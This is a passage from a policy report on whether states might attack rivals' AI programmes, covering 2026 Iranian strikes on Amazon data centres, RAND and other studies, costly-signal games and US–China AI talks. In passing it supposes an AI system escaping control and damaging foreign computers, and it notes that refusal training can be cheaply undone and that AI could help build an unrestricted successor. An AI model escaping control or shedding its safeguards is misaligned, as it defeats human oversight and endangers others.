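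Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the sites had any military use or whether the attacks had hindered anyone's armed forces. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air-defence missiles, and that the attacks put pressure on cloud services that governments and armed forces buy.

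The digital-rights group SMEX says further attacks damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain in March and April, and cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September Amazon said it had been unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the UAE (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

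These attacks support the claim that large data centres are vulnerable, since drones put some of them out of action for more than six months. They are weaker evidence that an attack could stop an AI project. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, which is easier for ordinary cloud services than for training a leading model on a huge number of linked chips. The attacks also provide little evidence about escalation. Iran was already at war with the United States and was hitting airports and energy plants in the same Gulf states, so nobody can isolate the response to the data centre attacks.

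Lawyers disagree about whether Iran could lawfully attack these sites. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial data centres may sometimes be military objectives if they support AI used by armed forces. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the Iranian attacks were likely war crimes. An analysis by Just Security also discusses the precautions an attacker must take when civilians use the same data centre. These sources all concern attacks during a war, but a government that bombed a rival's data centre in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all.

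Building data centres away from cities, as MAIM advises, puts fewer lives at risk, but banks that depend on a remote site will still lose service if an attack destroys it. To avoid this, states would have to keep the computers that develop advanced AI separate from those that run everyday services. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised infrastructure as something the two powers could agree on.

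The attacks have made companies and governments reconsider where and how to build. In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, though officials had announced it as the first tenant, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

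## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme, and what could lower the risk

Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, but during a war that had already begun. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme in order to stop it, so estimates of how likely this is rely on theory, nuclear history and exercises in which people act out a crisis. The estimates differ widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high end and Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end.

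### What an attack would depend on

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They asked what makes preventive war likely in general, then applied the answers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. They also worked through three scenarios. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four key variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

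Three of these variables also matter in the bargaining model. One is the expected shift, which is the fall in a state's chances from p to q. With AGI, much depends on how long the shift would last. A state that expected to copy or steal its rival's system within months would have little reason to risk a war, but a state that expected to fall behind for good might think its chances would drop almost to zero.

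An attack on an AI project would probably achieve less than the raid on Osirak did, because the researchers and saved copies of their models could survive. It would also risk more, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

The bargaining model leaves out the fourth variable because it assumes that the rising state will use its new strength, but a rival's leaders may not expect it to. Israel refrained from attacking Algeria's nuclear plants partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Similarly, an American president would be very unlikely to bomb a British laboratory for overtaking OpenAI.

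The RAND study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Beliefs matter so much because leaders would have to decide before anyone could measure what AGI does. By contrast, the American officials who considered bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964 already knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

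RAND saw the effect of such beliefs in exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the American government to respond more aggressively, which would have meant bypassing its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, but officials might use those procedures to question the evidence for an attack.

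Import AI points out that experts who convince leaders that AI will soon transform the world may also give them a reason to attack a rival. Saying nothing is not much safer, because leaders who learn of the danger late may act in a hurry.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In discussions of MAIM, by contrast, it is usually the state that is behind that sabotages the leader. A state that already had AGI would know what its rival stood to gain, and AI might have given it easier ways to attack. The nuclear record fits this, since the United States and Israel already had nuclear weapons when they attacked other states' programmes. States without nuclear weapons have rarely attacked the nuclear sites of states that have them, and none of those attacks succeeded.

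### Reasons for doubt, and what could overturn them

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think racing to build AGI is dangerous but doubt it would lead to a preventive war. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and they expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack also might not eliminate the rival's programme. Finally, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

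Disbelief in superintelligence is the least reliable of these protections. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising Congress called for developing AGI through a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about superintelligence. Leaders who do not take superintelligence seriously will also underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

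Fear of nuclear war is a better reason to expect restraint, but it might not always be enough. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's best AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. The comparison is only partly alarming, because President Kennedy, who had photographs of the Soviet missiles, chose a naval blockade and a bargain over an air strike. But an intelligence explosion would be harder to confirm with photographs and might leave less time to bargain.

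A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories, and make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. War seems more likely to start this way than with an air raid on American or Chinese data centres, because the dispute over Taiwan already exists and nobody would have to decide to attack an AI programme.

AI could also make war more likely by making military strength harder to judge. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure AI capability. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Both governments could then expect to win, which is Fearon's problem of secrecy.

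### Whether speed or ambiguity is more dangerous

In 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked several experts how a race to AGI would affect international security. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether governments should want AGI to arrive sooner or later.

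Sarah Kreps, who also worked on the studies of nuclear strikes and cyberattacks described earlier, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities, intentions and limits. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and would prefer a shorter wait if the main governments could follow each other's progress through test results and the size of training runs. AGI might then help to prevent crises. For example, a government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade before ordering one.

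Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks fast, unrestrained competition is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies are already taking less care over safety to keep up. A few years ago they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test one. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allow each company to relax its safeguards if others do.

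Kreps's argument requires development to be both fast and open, but competition tends to make it secretive. She acknowledges that a state may fall behind if it reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own. Openness would also do little to prevent a war that a state starts because it correctly expects to grow weaker relative to its rival. In 1941, Japanese planners had clear projections of their navy's decline relative to the American navy, which gave them a reason to fight sooner.

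Brundage has better evidence for accidents than for war, because his examples are about how companies test their products. He thinks AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models, so other countries will not be far behind the leader. If anything, this suggests that preventive war is less likely, because a government that can steal a model has less reason to bomb the data centre that made it.

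James Fearon, whose theory of war this report uses, argues that even AGI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, using a plan it could not test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect vital computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. A perfect missile defence would face similar obstacles. He concludes that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

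If Fearon is right, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal has much less to lose from a rival's AGI than MAIM's supporters think. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack. Fearon's argument is therefore more useful if military planners in Beijing, Moscow and Washington know and accept it.

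RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary republished in Argentina, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure for preventive action but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

### What rivals can see of faster AI research

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published evidence that AI research was speeding up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. This is a step towards, but still short of, the fully automated research that MAIM's supporters would treat as a red line.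 The evidence fits Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's.

Such findings give rivals a rough view of the shift in power they fear. Chinese officials no longer need spies to learn that a leading American company's research is accelerating. But METR relied on internal data that outsiders do not have, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The title of another METR report from that month describes a further problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A rival can see that the pace has increased, which is enough to cause alarm, but it cannot easily tell how far the process has gone or when it might become impossible to catch up. It therefore lacks the information to judge whether an attack would be justified or too late.

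Espionage may fill some of the gap. Delaney thinks American projects are not secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. He also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so they could see the data and still not expect a sudden shift. This would make an early attack less likely, but China could react more abruptly if they changed their minds.

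### Why a promise not to use AI against a rival is hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". Their aim is to protect the United States by giving its rivals less reason to start a preventive war. Their proposals concern the government rather than the companies that build AI, but they think rivals may not see much difference between the two. They cite Chinese military researchers who treated a Google company's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

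A promise is easy to make, so a rival will want evidence that the United States means it. A costly signal provides that evidence through an expense or penalty. Costly signals differ in when the state incurs the loss and whether the loss depends on what the state does later.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
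| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the money if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party |

A simple game shows how tying hands could work. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It may be restrained or aggressive, and state B cannot tell which. A first makes a public promise, and breaking it would cost A an amount m. B then decides whether to attack, which would cost each side c. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A would gain V from dominating B but lose m by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if

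**m ≥ V**

If an aggressive A values dominance at 10 and loses 3 by breaking the promise, it gains 7 overall by breaking it. If it would lose 12, even an aggressive A will keep the promise, so B can safely hold back. The promise works by changing A's incentives. B still does not know A's intentions, because both types would make the promise to avoid being attacked.

Sunk and instalment costs do not change what A gains from dominance, so they can only work by revealing A's intentions. They do this poorly because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. It will accept any cost that a restrained state would accept, wait until it has its advantage, and then attack.

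Two features of powerful AI make the problem worse. One, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may mean little to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. If the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad as a guarantee, the deposit would equal about 3 per cent of a year's output for a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times as large. Damage to a state's reputation might also matter less, because a dominant state would depend less on other countries' goodwill.

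The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. A new leader may not feel bound by an old promise, and the same leader may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Iran made its nuclear agreement with one American president in 2015, and another abandoned it in 2018. A Chinese leader who fully trusted the current American government would still have to consider whether the next one would honour its promises.

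### Making an attack impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to trample a rival, so the rival would not have to judge American intentions. For example, American AI systems might be unable to design new superweapons, or might refuse every request to do so, including those from the American government.

Such a guarantee would be very hard to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with the full model can cheaply undo its refusal training. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

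A rival would also have to verify that the American systems it could see were safe and that the United States had no others. Ruling out secret data centres would require tracking large numbers of chips across the country. Such openness could show an enemy what to attack or steal, as Iran fears with its uranium.

Patell and Guest suggest weaker measures that the United States could take sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop using its most secretive reporting rules for weapons developed with AI. Congress could strengthen its control over decisions to use force, though it would have to word any bill carefully. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or that the president expects to last,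 more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

These steps could also backfire. If the United States suddenly adopted special rules for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

The more speculative ideas would put American assets at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. One drawback is that the host may be unable to protect the data centres, as the war in the Gulf has shown.

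Another idea is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty can make a promise more credible, but it doesn't necessarily make the dispute easier to settle. When the sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, it responded by cooperating less.

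### How much reassurance would be enough

Patell and Guest accept that none of this would satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample that rival. But a rival would probably doubt that such an advantage was possible, or that the United States would get it or use it this way. Reassurance only has to keep the rival's overall fear below the point at which war looks better.

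Uncertainty about what AI will do can make an attack much less attractive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy China as an independent state. The overall risk is 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). An attack with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the American project would lower that risk by 5 percentage points, which would not justify a 10 per cent chance of national destruction in a nuclear war. If the leaders were certain of all three things, the same attack would lower the risk by 50 points, and they might accept the danger.

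In the uncertain case, American reassurances that lowered the last figure from 40 to 20 per cent would halve the benefit of attacking, to 2.5 points. The reassurances would help even if China did not completely trust the United States, and they would not have to last for ever if China expected to catch up within a few years.

America's reputation makes it harder to reassure China. Cebul and colleagues found that a record of restraint makes assurances more believable, but the United States attacked Iran in 2026 while its envoys were still negotiating. China is far stronger than Iran and can expect more caution, but its leaders have recent evidence that Washington may attack even during talks.

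### Mutual restraint and resilience

Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure rivals about what it would do after winning the AI race, while Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects during it. His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", also includes better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind, and preparations to keep society running after an attack or an AI accident. These preparations would cover disaster recovery and the protection of power grids and data centres. He also wants each side to remain able to retaliate, so that neither could expect a lead in AI to let it attack with impunity.

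This strategy depends on Mazarr's assumption that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and he accepts that a single profound threshold could change everything. He thinks the more immediate dangers are smaller, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which both governments have reason to prevent. If he is right, each side gives up little by promising not to attack. But if one country could win within weeks, the other would be tempted to break its promise when it mattered most.

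RAND's AGI Rideout strategy assumes less about how AI will develop. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They propose that it make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The United States could begin without an agreement, which is an advantage while trust is low. But the strategy still assumes that resilience and countermeasures can keep up with AI. If AI progressed very quickly, a defence that took years to build might be out of date by the time it was ready.

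China might fear that it could no longer stop a well-protected American project. Defences against Chinese weapons could add to this fear if they seemed to threaten China's ability to retaliate. This security dilemma is a reason to combine Rideout with some of the reassurance that Patell and Guest describe.

### American–Chinese talks in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about these risks but have made few firm commitments. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026). After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

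An incident channel could help prevent accidental and inadvertent escalation. If an important Chinese training run failed and officials suspected American sabotage, they could ask Washington before responding. If an American AI system escaped control and damaged Chinese computers, Washington could explain what had happened. A channel would not solve the commitment problem, and it would be less useful against deliberate sabotage because the attacker would probably deny responsibility.

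The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

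Such a rule would address a real danger. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" that partly automated nuclear retaliation, and they think a weaker state that was losing ground might be drawn to something similar. But the rule would allow a person to order an attack on a rival's data centres. No published account of the Shenzhen talks mentions a promise not to sabotage each other's AI projects or use superintelligence against each other. That same month, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

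Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Without an agreed text, each government can later give its own version of what it promised. That makes the promise easier to break and gives a rival less reason to rely on it.
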